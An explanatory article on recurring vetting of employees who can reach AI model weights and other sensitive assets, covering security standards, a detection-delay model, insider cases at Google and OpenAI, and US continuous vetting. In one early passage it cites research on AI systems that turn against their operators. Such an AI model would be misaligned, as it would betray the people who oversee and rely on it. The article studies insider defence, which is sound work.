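# Recurring personnel vetting for staff with access to sensitive AI assets

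## What recurring vetting is and why employers repeat it

Recurring vetting means checking people again after an employer has hired them and given them access to something that needs protection. Government agencies apply it to holders of security clearances, and nuclear plants and pathogen laboratories apply it to staff who can reach dangerous material. Security specialists now urge AI companies to adopt it because some employees at these companies can copy or alter assets that foreign states and competitors have strong reasons to want. Google and OpenAI have had insider incidents.

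### The main terms

An insider, in the broad sense, is a person with authorised access who could use it to cause harm, knowingly or not. An engineer who sells files to a competitor and a colleague whom a stranger persuades to reveal a password are both insiders.

Sensitive AI assets are model weights, unreleased models, training code, research methods and the systems that protect them. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft security standard for AI companies, also includes the data that goes into a model, which an adversary could poison, and the model's outputs, which an adversary could use to reverse-engineer it.

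Recurring vetting covers every check an employer makes on a person after initial screening, which takes place before the employer hires them or first gives them access. In periodic re-screening, the employer repeats some or all of the checks at a fixed interval. US agencies used to reinvestigate clearance holders every five to ten years, according to *DCSA Enrolls U.S. Security Clearance Holders in Continuous Vetting Program*, a release on DVIDS, the US military's news service.

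Continuous vetting uses automated record searches that raise alerts between scheduled checks or in place of them. The 960th Cyberspace Wing's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting* describes an early case in which the system alerted officials to a fugitive arrest warrant for attempted murder and felony assault. With periodic checks alone, officials could have gone years without learning of such a warrant. An event-driven review is a new check triggered by a specified event, such as a change of role, an arrest or a reported contact.

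Adjudication is the decision, after a check, on whether a person keeps access. An access tier is the level an employer assigns to a job based on the harm its access could cause. The tier determines how thorough the checks are and how often they are repeated.

Employers often monitor computer use alongside recurring vetting. Monitoring software records what staff do with their access, while vetting covers their circumstances and conduct more generally, including much that happens outside work.

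### Why one check is not enough

The security argument for repeating vetting is that an employer first judges a person on the facts at one moment, and those facts change. Martin and Mercer (2025) make a general version of this argument in *I'm Sorry Dave*. Paul Martin formerly headed the British government's centre for protecting national infrastructure, and Sarah Mercer works at the Alan Turing Institute. They mainly examine whether the lessons of personnel security also apply to AI systems that turn against their operators, but they begin with people.

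They define a human insider more narrowly than above, as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. They then sort an organisation's defences by when they apply. Pre-trust measures, such as pre-employment screening, come before the organisation decides to trust someone. In-trust measures come after it has granted access, and foundations, such as governance and culture, support the whole. Recurring vetting is an in-trust measure, as are confidential channels for colleagues to raise concerns and software that flags unusual behaviour.

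One of Martin and Mercer's guiding principles is that insider risk is "dynamic and adaptive", meaning that it changes over time, sometimes quickly, and the people behind it adjust to the defences they meet. They support this with a finding from case histories that most known human insiders became active only after they had joined, while fewer joined with hostile intentions already formed. If that is right, even a flawless initial screening would miss most cases, because there would be nothing to find at the time of the check.

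The finding covers only known insiders, and Martin and Mercer warn that the most capable ones may never be discovered. A spy who planned the infiltration in advance is probably harder to catch than an employee who turned because of anger or debt, so the true share of infiltrators may be higher than in the case files. That would be a reason to strengthen initial screening, but it would not weaken the case for later checks, which also give an employer a second chance to catch an infiltrator.

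In practice, most of the changes are ordinary. A divorce or medical emergency can leave a solvent employee with debts they cannot pay. An employee may marry into a family that lives under a government known to pressure relatives abroad, or come to resent an employer they once admired.

An employee's job also changes over time. Martin and Mercer describe "privilege creep", in which employees accumulate access because nobody cancels their old rights when they move to a new role. An engineer screened for a junior post may be able to reach the company's most valuable models five years later, based only on that first check.

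The evidence for recurring vetting is weaker than some security manuals suggest. Martin and Mercer call the evidence base on insider risk "flimsy" and report that practitioners are still struggling to find valid and reliable predictors of which staff will become insider threats. The argument for repeating checks therefore rests much more on case histories and reasoning about how people's lives change than on measured reductions in harm.

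### What the general standards require

Two widely used security standards nevertheless call for repeated screening. One is *SP 800-53*, a catalogue of security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its Personnel Screening control, PS-3, instructs organisations to screen individuals before authorising access to a system and to rescreen them under conditions that each organisation defines. Where those conditions call for rescreening, the organisation also sets how often it takes place. NIST adds that an organisation may set different conditions and frequencies for different staff, depending on the information their systems hold.

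The version of the catalogue used in FedRAMP's *Personnel Security (PS)* listing still had this wording in May 2026. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, has not filled in the blank either.

When a person moves to another position, a neighbouring control, PS-5, requires the organisation to confirm that they still need their existing access and to change it if they do not. This addresses privilege creep, but an employer can comply without learning anything new about the person.

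Control 6.1 of ISO/IEC 27001 (2022), the international standard against which companies certify their information security, requires background checks "prior to joining the organization and on an ongoing basis". The checks must take account of applicable laws, regulations and ethics, and be proportional to the needs of the business, the classification of the information and the perceived risks. The wording is odd because it applies even the ongoing checks to "all candidates to become personnel", who by definition have not yet joined.

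BIS's *IS/ISO/IEC 27002 : 2022* (2022), the Indian edition of the companion guidance, recommends that employers repeat checks periodically to confirm that personnel remain suitable, depending on how critical the role is. It also recommends that they consider more detailed checks when a promotion brings access to confidential information. The guidance covers part-time and temporary staff, and it recommends writing screening requirements into contracts with suppliers of outside workers.

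Neither standard sets a re-screening interval. A company could re-screen its system administrators every ten years and still comply with PS-3, as long as it had specified that interval. Under the ISO/IEC standard, a company may omit a control if it documents its reasons. Thiergart and colleagues propose intervals for AI companies, ranging from 18 months for the lowest tier to 13 months for the highest.

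### One cycle, step by step

A re-screening cycle starts with the risk level of the job. Under another NIST control, PS-2, the organisation assigns a risk level to every position, sets screening criteria for the people who fill it and reviews the levels at intervals. The level depends on how much damage anyone in the post could do. Thiergart and colleagues propose five such tiers for AI companies, from ordinary corporate access to custody of model weights, and recommend that companies review the grading every year.

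In the United States, an employer that buys a background report from an outside company must follow the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, tells employers to give written notice in a stand-alone document and to get written permission. The Act covers decisions on retention, promotion and reassignment as well as hiring, so it applies to re-screening too.

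An employer may ask once for permission to run checks throughout the employment, if it says so clearly and conspicuously. According to the legal survey *Fair Credit Reporting Act*, a federal appeals court accepted such a blanket permission in *Kelchner v. Sycamore Manor Health Center* in 2005, but only for reports that do not rest on personal interviews. An employee may therefore have agreed to a check on a form from the first week of the job, many years before the check happens.

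The person then updates a questionnaire about addresses, relatives, finances, travel and similar matters. The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets people for clearances, still relies on this step, although it has stopped scheduled reinvestigations of contractors' cleared staff. Under DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026), those staff must submit a new questionnaire and signed releases every five years. The agency's reason is that current details from the individual make the automated searches more effective and save investigators the work of locating people.

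The next step is to search records. For US clearances, automated checks draw on criminal, terrorism and financial databases and on public records, according to DCSA's *Continuous Vetting*. A private company can use only the sources the law allows, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that this inherently limits private vetting.

A database match is only a lead, because two people may share a name and date of birth, or a court may have dropped the charge. In the American system, investigators must make reasonably exhaustive efforts to verify that adverse information belongs to the right person, and nobody may act on an automated result without follow-up and review (Office of the Director of National Intelligence [ODNI], 2020).

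Some cycles include an interview because the records and the questionnaire disagree or because the employee's tier requires one. Thiergart and colleagues reserve interviews with the employee and with referees for their two highest tiers. Interviews add legal duties when an outside company uses them to report on someone's character, reputation or way of life. The employer must tell the person, who may then ask for a summary of the report's scope and substance.

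Someone must then judge the results of the vetting. The fullest public account of how to do this is the US Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which bind every federal agency that grants clearances. Under the "whole-person concept", adjudicators weigh all available reliable information, favourable and unfavourable, past and present. They consider how serious and how recent the conduct was, how likely it is to recur, and whether it exposes the person to pressure.

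For people who already hold access, the adjudicator also considers whether they reported the problem themselves, answered truthfully and sought help. Besides approving or denying access, the adjudicator can continue it with a warning or on conditions such as extra monitoring, regular financial statements or counselling. The adjudicator may also suspend access while the facts remain unclear.

Under the American guidelines, adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, so the individual loses in a close case. A private employer that treated its staff this way could breach employment law, which in many countries requires the employer to justify a dismissal.

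The last step is appeal. A person who loses a US clearance can use the review proceedings that a presidential order provides, but the guidelines create no right to go to court. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer must give a person a copy of a background report before dismissing or reassigning them because of it, so that they can point out mistakes. After the decision, the person can dispute the report's accuracy with the company that compiled it and has 60 days to request another free copy from that company.

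### What the checks can reveal

The ISO/IEC guidance on initial screening includes checks of references, the curriculum vitae and academic qualifications. An employer gains little by repeating these checks, because a degree that was genuine at hiring is still genuine. Recurring vetting is more useful for things that can change.

| Check | Usual source | Change that a repeat can reveal |
|---|---|---|
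| Identity | Passport or other official document | A new name or nationality; a worker who is not the person the company hired |
| Criminal record | Police and court records | An arrest or conviction since the last check; a build-up of minor offences |
| Credit | Credit report, sometimes financial statements | Unpaid debts, or borrowing to cover gambling losses |
| Foreign ties | Questionnaire, interview | New relatives, property or business interests abroad |
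| Outside jobs | Questionnaire, public registers | Paid or unpaid work that conflicts with the person's duties |
| Conduct at work | The employer's own personnel and computer records | Mishandling of protected files; attempts to see material beyond the job's needs |

Financial checks under the American guidelines look for both heavy debt and unexplained wealth. A person who is deep in debt is at greater risk of turning to illegal acts for money, while unexplained wealth may come from crime, including espionage. An ordinary credit report is better at revealing debt than unexplained wealth. Debt alone is also a weak signal, because many honest people have it. Adjudicators are therefore more lenient with people whose financial problems arose from events such as job loss, illness or divorce, provided they acted responsibly afterwards.

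Foreign ties need similar care. The Security Executive Agent is concerned about divided allegiance or exposure to pressure, and the assessment depends partly on which country is involved. A second citizenship does not disqualify anyone by itself, and casual, infrequent contact with people abroad counts in the person's favour.

Reviewing conduct at work intrudes less on private life than any other check employers can make, and it may be among the more informative. In a passage that Thiergart and colleagues quote, NIST refers to "compelling evidence" that some kinds of insider crime often follow visible trouble at work, such as lasting disgruntlement and conflicts with coworkers. NIST also warns that using personnel records this way could raise significant privacy concerns.

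Some checks depend much more than others on the employee's honesty. Arrests and defaults appear in records that someone else keeps, but a new foreign business partner or an unpaid advisory role may not appear in any record the employer can lawfully search. The employer then learns of it from the questionnaire or a colleague, if at all.

### How long a change can go unnoticed

How long an employer remains unaware of a change depends on how often it checks and how good the checks are. Suppose an employer re-screens a person every T months, and a relevant change occurs at a random moment between two checks. The wait until the next check is then equally likely to be anything from zero to T months, so it averages T/2 months.

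Checks also miss things. Let p be the probability that any single check notices the change, independently of the others. The average number of checks up to and including the successful one is 1/p. The first comes after T/2 months on average, and each of the remaining 1/p − 1 adds another T months:

mean delay = T/2 + (1/p − 1)T = T(1/p − 1/2)

If each check has a 50% chance of detecting a change (p = 0.5), the old American interval of five years (T = 60) gives a mean delay of 60 × 1.5 = 90 months, or seven and a half years. The 13-month interval that Thiergart and colleagues propose for the most sensitive jobs gives a mean delay of 19.5 months.

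Screening more often can make up for a poor check only up to a point. If a check detects only one change in ten, re-screening every 13 months gives a mean delay of 123.5 months, longer than the five-year schedule with the better check. A perfect check every five years would reduce the mean delay to 30 months.

The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, and several of the model's assumptions are unrealistic. Changes do not arrive at random moments, because a person who knows the schedule can wait until a check has passed before taking a bribe or a second job, which makes the delay until the next check close to T instead of T/2. Many people will also leave the company within 90 months.

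The most doubtful assumption is that repeated checks are independent. If a search missed a foreign contact last year because no database records it, the same search will miss it again this year. Suppose half of all changes are easy to notice (p = 0.9) and half are hard (p = 0.1). The average p is still 0.5, but the mean delay rises to about 303 months on the five-year schedule and 66 months on the 13-month one, almost entirely because of the hard half. If a change leaves no trace, p is zero and repeated checks never find it.

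Other assumptions err in the opposite direction. Debts tend to grow and become easier to see, and a colleague's report or an event-driven review can reveal a problem between scheduled checks.

The formula also measures the time until somebody notices a change, not the time until harm occurs. An employee who decides to copy model weights may need only days to do it, and withdrawing their access a year later does not recover the copy.

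## Two insider cases at AI companies: Google and OpenAI

Two criminal cases in San Francisco provide real dates for testing how soon repeated checks would detect a change. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of stealing trade secrets about AI infrastructure. In October 2026, prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, with secretly recording conversations at the company. He has pleaded not guilty, and the allegations remain unproved.

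### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding started work at Google on 13 May 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he helped develop the software that runs Google's supercomputing data centres, where the company trains large AI models. The job gave him authorised access to confidential files about the hardware, the software and the models. Prosecutors said Google limited the most sensitive files to staff whose duties related to them. According to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), Ding's lawyers argued at trial that a wide range of employees and contractors could open many of the documents.

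On 21 May 2022, three years into the job, Ding began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account. He continued at intervals until 2 May 2023, uploading more than 1,000 files in total. He copied their contents into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. The files described Google's custom AI chips, its graphics-processor systems, a network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The indictment lists seven categories of trade secrets, none of which consists of model weights.

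On 13 June 2022, about three weeks after the first upload, Ding began to receive emails from the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company. The emails indicated that Rongshu had offered to make him chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and stock. Ding was in China from 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023, and from December he took part in meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By 30 May 2023 he had founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan, and was its chief executive. He did not tell Google about either company.

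As far as the indictment shows, Google noticed nothing until 2 December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files from China, this time to a second personal account. On 8 December he told a company investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He also signed a statement that he had deleted every copy. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned.

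Around 29 December Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing the month before. The company then suspended his network access, locked his laptop and searched his network history, where it found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Investigators also watched footage from the entrance to his building, which showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge on three days in December when Ding was in China. The colleague said Ding had asked for this so that he would appear to be at the office.

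The jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending to benefit a foreign government or knowing that the theft will do so. According to trial evidence summarised in the US Department of Justice's release on the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. The download therefore came after he signed the statement about deletion.

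In August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade-secret convictions stand. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison minus one day, having found the standard range of zero to six months too lenient (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

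### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI in July 2025. He had a degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a new master's degree from Berkeley and internships at Meta, Microsoft and SAP, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). He had been a permanent US resident since 2020 and had no criminal record. OpenAI paid him $385,000 a year and granted him $2.2 million in equity when he joined, according to a prosecution memorandum described in CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. An initial screening for crimes, debts or false qualifications would probably have cleared him.

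The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) gives the charge as using a device, or trying to use one, to intercept spoken conversations. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) notes that the grand jury's indictment of 27 October also charges interception, but not theft of trade secrets or economic espionage.

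Prosecutors allege that Alfozan hid an audio recorder in an executive conference room on or about 28 September 2026. OpenAI staff found it two days later, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The recorder's contents were encrypted. According to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026), cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded him near the room nearly a dozen times that month, although he had no authority to use it. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and the FBI says the camera filmed him checking behind the television. Staff also opened a bag he had left unattended and found his identification and a similar recorder. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October.

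Prosecutors also allege that Alfozan used an internal tool to ask about the company's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars, and looked for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and about who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. In the days before the installation, prosecutors say, he used his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to build a continuous recorder and encrypt its memory card.

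They also allege that he exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026. The royal, whom prosecutors have not named, invited him to join a Saudi AI initiative and wrote in May 2026 that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. He allegedly agreed, but said he would not leave until his stock vested. The detention filing does not allege that the royal told him to install the recorder or steal anything, according to UA.News' *US prosecutors reveal OpenAI case defendant’s contacts with Saudi prince* (2026).

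Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November. His first lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and attributed his planned move to Saudi Arabia to family and immigration circumstances. His present lawyer, David Rizk, told the court in a filing that Alfozan "has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government" and had let investigators examine his phone. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) covers both this filing and the government's reply of 23 November, in which prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of recordings made at OpenAI throughout September. Many involved discussions of what "may be trade secrets".

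The government has since been less firm about espionage than it was in its early press statements. In November prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. Judge Alex Tse released him on a $1 million bond on 24 November, saying "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now". At the same hearing a prosecutor said that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that in early December prosecutors asked for him to be returned to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

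### What re-screening would have found

The tables below compare the warning signs in each case with the dates on which the company would have re-screened the person, had it done so every year or every five years on the anniversary of their first day. The entries for Alfozan are based on the prosecution's account, which is assumed to be accurate only for this comparison. "Never" means that the person would have left the company before the next check, or that no lawful check would have revealed the sign.

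**Ding, hired May 2019**

| Warning sign | Present at hiring? | Lawful check that could find it | Checks every 12 months | Checks every five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads to a personal account, 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023 | No | Search of the company's network logs | May 2023, almost 12 months after the first upload | Never |
| Job offer from Rongshu, by June 2022 | No | Questionnaire or interview, if he answered truthfully | May 2023, after 11 months | Never |
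| Five months in China from October 2022 | No | Travel questions; login records | May 2023, after six and a half months | Never |
| Running Zhisuan, by 30 May 2023 | No | Questionnaire; search of company registers | Never, unless traces existed before the May 2023 check | Never |
| Investor pitch in November 2023 and false badge scans in December | No | Public sources for the pitch; cameras or a colleague for the scans | Never | Never |

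**Alfozan, hired July 2025 (allegations)**

| Warning sign | Present at hiring? | Lawful check that could find it | Checks every 12 months | Checks every five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a Saudi royal, throughout 2025 and 2026 | Probably | Questionnaire or interview, if he answered truthfully | July 2026, a year after hiring | July 2030 |
| Invitation to a Saudi AI initiative, by May 2026 | Unknown | Questionnaire or interview, if he answered truthfully | July 2026, about two months after the May message | July 2030 |
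| Searches about rooms, calendars and Saudi visits, by late September 2026 | No | Logs of the internal tool | July 2027, after about ten months | July 2030 |
| Research on building a recorder, September 2026 | No | None, because the account was his wife's | Never | Never |
| Repeated visits to the area near the room, September 2026 | No | Cameras; colleagues | July 2027, after about ten months | July 2030 |

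Re-screening every five years would have come too late in both cases. Ding's first re-screening would have fallen in May 2024, four months after his last day at Google, and Alfozan's would have fallen almost four years after his arrest.

Annual checks do better, though in Ding's case they would have narrowly missed the uploads. The check of 13 May 2022 would have come eight days before his first upload, and the next one eleven days after the last upload in the series. An annual schedule starting from another date would probably have caught him while the uploads were under way. They stretched over 346 days, so a yearly check on a randomly chosen date has about a 95% chance (346/365) of falling between the first and the last, compared with about 19% for a five-yearly check.

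Even on the unlucky schedule, a search of the logs in May 2023 could have revealed the uploads seven months before Google found them, but more than 1,000 files had already left the company by then. Searching network logs is also closer to monitoring than to vetting. An annual check of only criminal records and credit would probably have found nothing about either man, since prosecutors have described no earlier arrest or money trouble for either.

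The questionnaire is the part of the vetting that most directly addresses the outside ties in both cases. But Google's employment agreement already prohibited competing work, and Ding broke that rule without telling anyone. He also signed a false statement about deleting files, so he probably would not have listed Rongshu on a form. Asking would still have been somewhat useful, because an employer that later discovers the lie can act on it without having to prove theft.

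A search of company registers would probably not have shown the offer from Rongshu. A company founder is easier to find, provided the employer searches Chinese records under the right name. Trial evidence suggests that Ding was already setting up his firm in early 2023.

Alfozan's case is harder to assess because the alleged contacts would have been lawful. If he had answered truthfully in July 2026 that a member of the royal family wanted him to come home and work on AI, OpenAI would have learned that a valued engineer had an attractive offer from a foreign state, as a fair number of AI engineers must. It might reasonably have asked more questions or kept him away from dealings with Saudi Arabia, but it would have had no grounds to accuse him of anything. The episode with the recorder came more than two months later. If the messages ran from the start of 2025, they also predate his hiring,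 and OpenAI could have asked about them in an initial screening.

Some of the signs were available only from company systems and colleagues. Google's logs recorded Ding's uploads from the first day, and the colleague who had his badge knew he was away. At OpenAI, the internal tool processed the alleged searches and cameras filmed the corridor. No employer may read an employee's private messages or a spouse's chatbot history without permission, so those parts of the Alfozan evidence had to come from investigators with legal powers.

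An event-driven review would have helped Google more than any fixed schedule. On 8 December 2023, an investigator confronted Ding about the new uploads, and Google accepted his signed assurance. Had Google instead searched his full network history that day and compared his badge record with the entrance cameras, it would have learned about the first 1,000 files and the false badge scans three weeks earlier than it did, before he downloaded the stolen material to his own computer.

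### How the companies have responded

AI companies were warning staff about spies before Alfozan's arrest. A Wall Street Journal report that Mint republished describes the training at OpenAI. In one scenario, a spy with a child befriends an employee at a playground and asks about work. OpenAI tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards in case cleaners are working for someone else. Some sessions cover agents who offer sex or romance. Staff at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

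This training prepares honest employees for an approach by an outsider and may prompt them to report it. It protects much less against someone who has already decided to take files, although trained colleagues might question a request to scan an absent person's badge.

The companies are also hiring people who have worked in counter-intelligence. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, considers such hiring new at the leading AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted* (2026). Most of the salaries range from $200,000 to about $500,000. In November OpenAI was looking for a senior global security investigator with counter-intelligence skills, and Anthropic wanted an engineer to track sophisticated adversaries. Anthropic has also added a former deputy director of the CIA to its national security advisory council. Such staff could carry out the event-driven review that Google needed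 in December 2023, but hiring them does not by itself mean that anyone is vetted again.

The third area of change is access, which has drawn the most criticism from OpenAI's own staff. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, that staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with rivals than about security. The main complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search that much material.

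An internal memo from 2023 had the title "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". Its author, Leopold Aschenbrenner, worked at the company as a researcher at the time. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote publicly that AI leaders care more about speed than security.

OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in defences against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions show the programme "doing its job". It said much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights. The company has restricted access to sensitive research and now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. In August, a month before staff found the recorder, a senior executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources.

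Both accounts may be partly right, since the complaints mostly concern earlier years and the reply describes current practice. Tighter access would have limited what someone in Ding's position could copy only if his job had not required the files, and it would not have prevented recording in a conference room.

### Cases that nobody detected

Two cases cannot show how many insiders AI companies have. They would suggest about four in total if employers catch half of all insiders, or about twenty if employers catch one in ten. Nothing in either court file helps to choose between those rates. Randy Watt, whose firm sells security assessments, told the Wall Street Journal, without offering data, that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there", which would imply that companies catch about one in seven.

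The known cases are also skewed towards people who left a trace. Ding uploaded files through a network that recorded him, then presented his company in public. OpenAI's staff found a physical object. The US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* announced charges against three engineers over trade secrets from Google and other companies. Google's internal security systems detected the activity of one of them, according to L'Orient Today's *US charges engineers with sending Google trade secrets to Iran*. An engineer who reads only the documents that the job requires, remembers the important parts and describes them to a competitor in person would leave none of these traces.

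That skew makes it risky to conclude from these cases that monitoring works and vetting does not. Court files cover people whom an employer hired, trusted and later caught. They leave out applicants who withdrew when they saw the vetting questionnaire, and employees who admitted to a debt or an approach from abroad and were moved to less sensitive work before any harm occurred.

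## US security clearances: from fixed intervals to continuous vetting

A US security clearance is the government's decision that a person may see classified information. For decades, agencies reviewed clearances at fixed intervals and otherwise only when a problem came to their attention. Since 2020 they have been replacing the scheduled reviews with automated searches of records. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does vetting that covers more than four million people, according to ClearanceJobs (2026), a site for cleared job seekers. DCSA stopped accepting almost all requests for scheduled reinvestigations at the end of June 2026.

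### Five, ten and fifteen years

Clearances have three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, ranked by the damage that disclosure of the information could do. According to *Security Clearance and Periodic Reinvestigations*, the old rules required a reinvestigation at least every 15 years for Confidential, 10 for Secret and 5 for Top Secret. An agency could reinvestigate a Top Secret holder at any time within the five years, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard C—Single Scope Background Investigation Periodic Reinvestigation (SSBI-PR)*.

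A Top Secret reinvestigation repeated much of the original work. The person filled in the forms again, and investigators searched FBI and other national files, local police records and credit reports for the years since the last check. They also interviewed the person, colleagues, supervisors, character references, neighbours and any spouse the person had divorced since then. Investigators reviewed people with Secret clearances half as often and less thoroughly, relying mostly on national, police and credit records.

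The interviews took a lot of time, and the government ran short of investigators, especially after it dropped USIS, its largest supplier of them, in 2014. By April 2018, the number of pending investigations had reached 725,000, according to ClearanceJobs. That figure includes initial investigations and reinvestigations, and some pending work is normal, since the government's current target is about 100,000 cases. Still, a Top Secret holder whose reinvestigation started a year late went six years without one instead of five.

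The number of pending investigations had fallen below 214,000 by January 2020, partly because agencies were allowed to defer reinvestigations. The drop therefore does not show that investigators had caught up.

### Snowden and the Washington Navy Yard

Two cases in 2013 made the length of the intervals a political problem, but only one is good evidence against long intervals.

Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large collection of files about the agency's surveillance programmes that June. USIS had reinvestigated him in 2011, on schedule. The Wall Street Journal later reported that a federal review had faulted the investigators for not verifying Snowden's account of a past security violation and for obtaining significant information only from his mother and his girlfriend.

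Snowden's next reinvestigation would have been due in 2016, three years after he left the country. An automated search of police and credit records would probably not have stopped him either, because the signs were in the NSA's own personnel and computer records. According to a 2016 report by the House Intelligence Committee, much of which Snowden disputes, he began downloading files in bulk in mid-2012, two weeks after a reprimand over a quarrel with NSA managers.

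Aaron Alexis, a computer technician working for a Navy subcontractor, shot and killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard on 16 September 2013. He entered with a valid pass. The Navy had given him a Secret clearance in March 2008, and his reinvestigation was due after ten years, more than four years after the shooting. After he received the clearance, police in Georgia arrested him for disorderly conduct, and in 2010 police in Texas arrested him after he fired a gun through his ceiling.

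A regular search of arrest records would have alerted the Navy to the Texas incident, but prosecutors did not charge Alexis, and an adjudicator might have let him keep his clearance. The most urgent warning came in August 2013, when he told police in Rhode Island that he was hearing voices and that people were following him. His employer withdrew his access for a few days, then restored it without telling the Defense Department. The Department could have learned of the episode only from the police or the company.

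### How automated searches replaced the schedule

In December 2015 Congress required agencies to check cleared staff and contractors more often. Section 11001 of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* calls for automated checks at least twice every five years. An agency that checks someone no more often than that must do so at random or irregular times, so a person who has just passed a check cannot assume the next one is far off.

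The law allows agencies to draw on government and commercial databases, credit agencies and social media. They may look for signs of vulnerability to blackmail, allegiance to another country and "change in ideology", among other things. An agency must tell people what they have to report about themselves, then wait 120 days before the first review. The law originally required each agency's inspector general to review the programme, but Congress removed that requirement in 2023.

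Congress meant these checks to come on top of scheduled reinvestigations. In 2017 an amended presidential order went further, extending continuous vetting to everyone the government vets and defining it as reviewing a person's background "at any time". In March 2018 senior officials launched Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform of all federal vetting. The Performance Accountability Council runs the reform. Its four leading members come from the White House budget office, the personnel office, the intelligence director's office and the Defense Department.

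The decisive step was ODNI's *Transforming Federal Personnel Vetting* (2020), a memorandum dated 3 February that the Office of Personnel Management also signed. It allowed agencies to count enrolment in continuous vetting as meeting the reinvestigation requirement for Secret and Top Secret staff, unless something in a person's record called their eligibility into question. An agency first had to certify that its programme met minimum standards. Agencies without access to such a programme had to keep reinvestigating staff.

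The U.S. Code still defines a periodic reinvestigation as one that updates an earlier investigation, every five years for Top Secret clearances. The two offices interpreted enrolment in continuous vetting as meeting this requirement.

The memorandum aimed to improve security and reduce the backlog. Agencies could reduce the backlog simply by investigating fewer people, so the shrinking backlog is poor evidence that security improved. Scheduled reinvestigations fell from 7,716 in early 2025 to 73 in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026).

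### From enrolment to a decision

An agency enrols a person as soon as it has recorded a favourable decision about them. Under ODNI's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards*, someone who works for several agencies has one primary agency, which handles the enrolment and tells the others about any alert. Enrolment ends when the person stops working for the government.

The system then searches records in seven required categories:

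- eligibility for a clearance
- terrorism
- criminal activity
- foreign travel
- suspicious financial activity
- credit reports
- public records, such as court judgments and bankruptcies

ODNI also requires agencies to add their own information, including security violations, misconduct investigations, records of computer use and reports from the person or from others. A private employer could gather much of this information, but it has no access to the terrorism files or to the reports that banks send the government about suspicious transactions.

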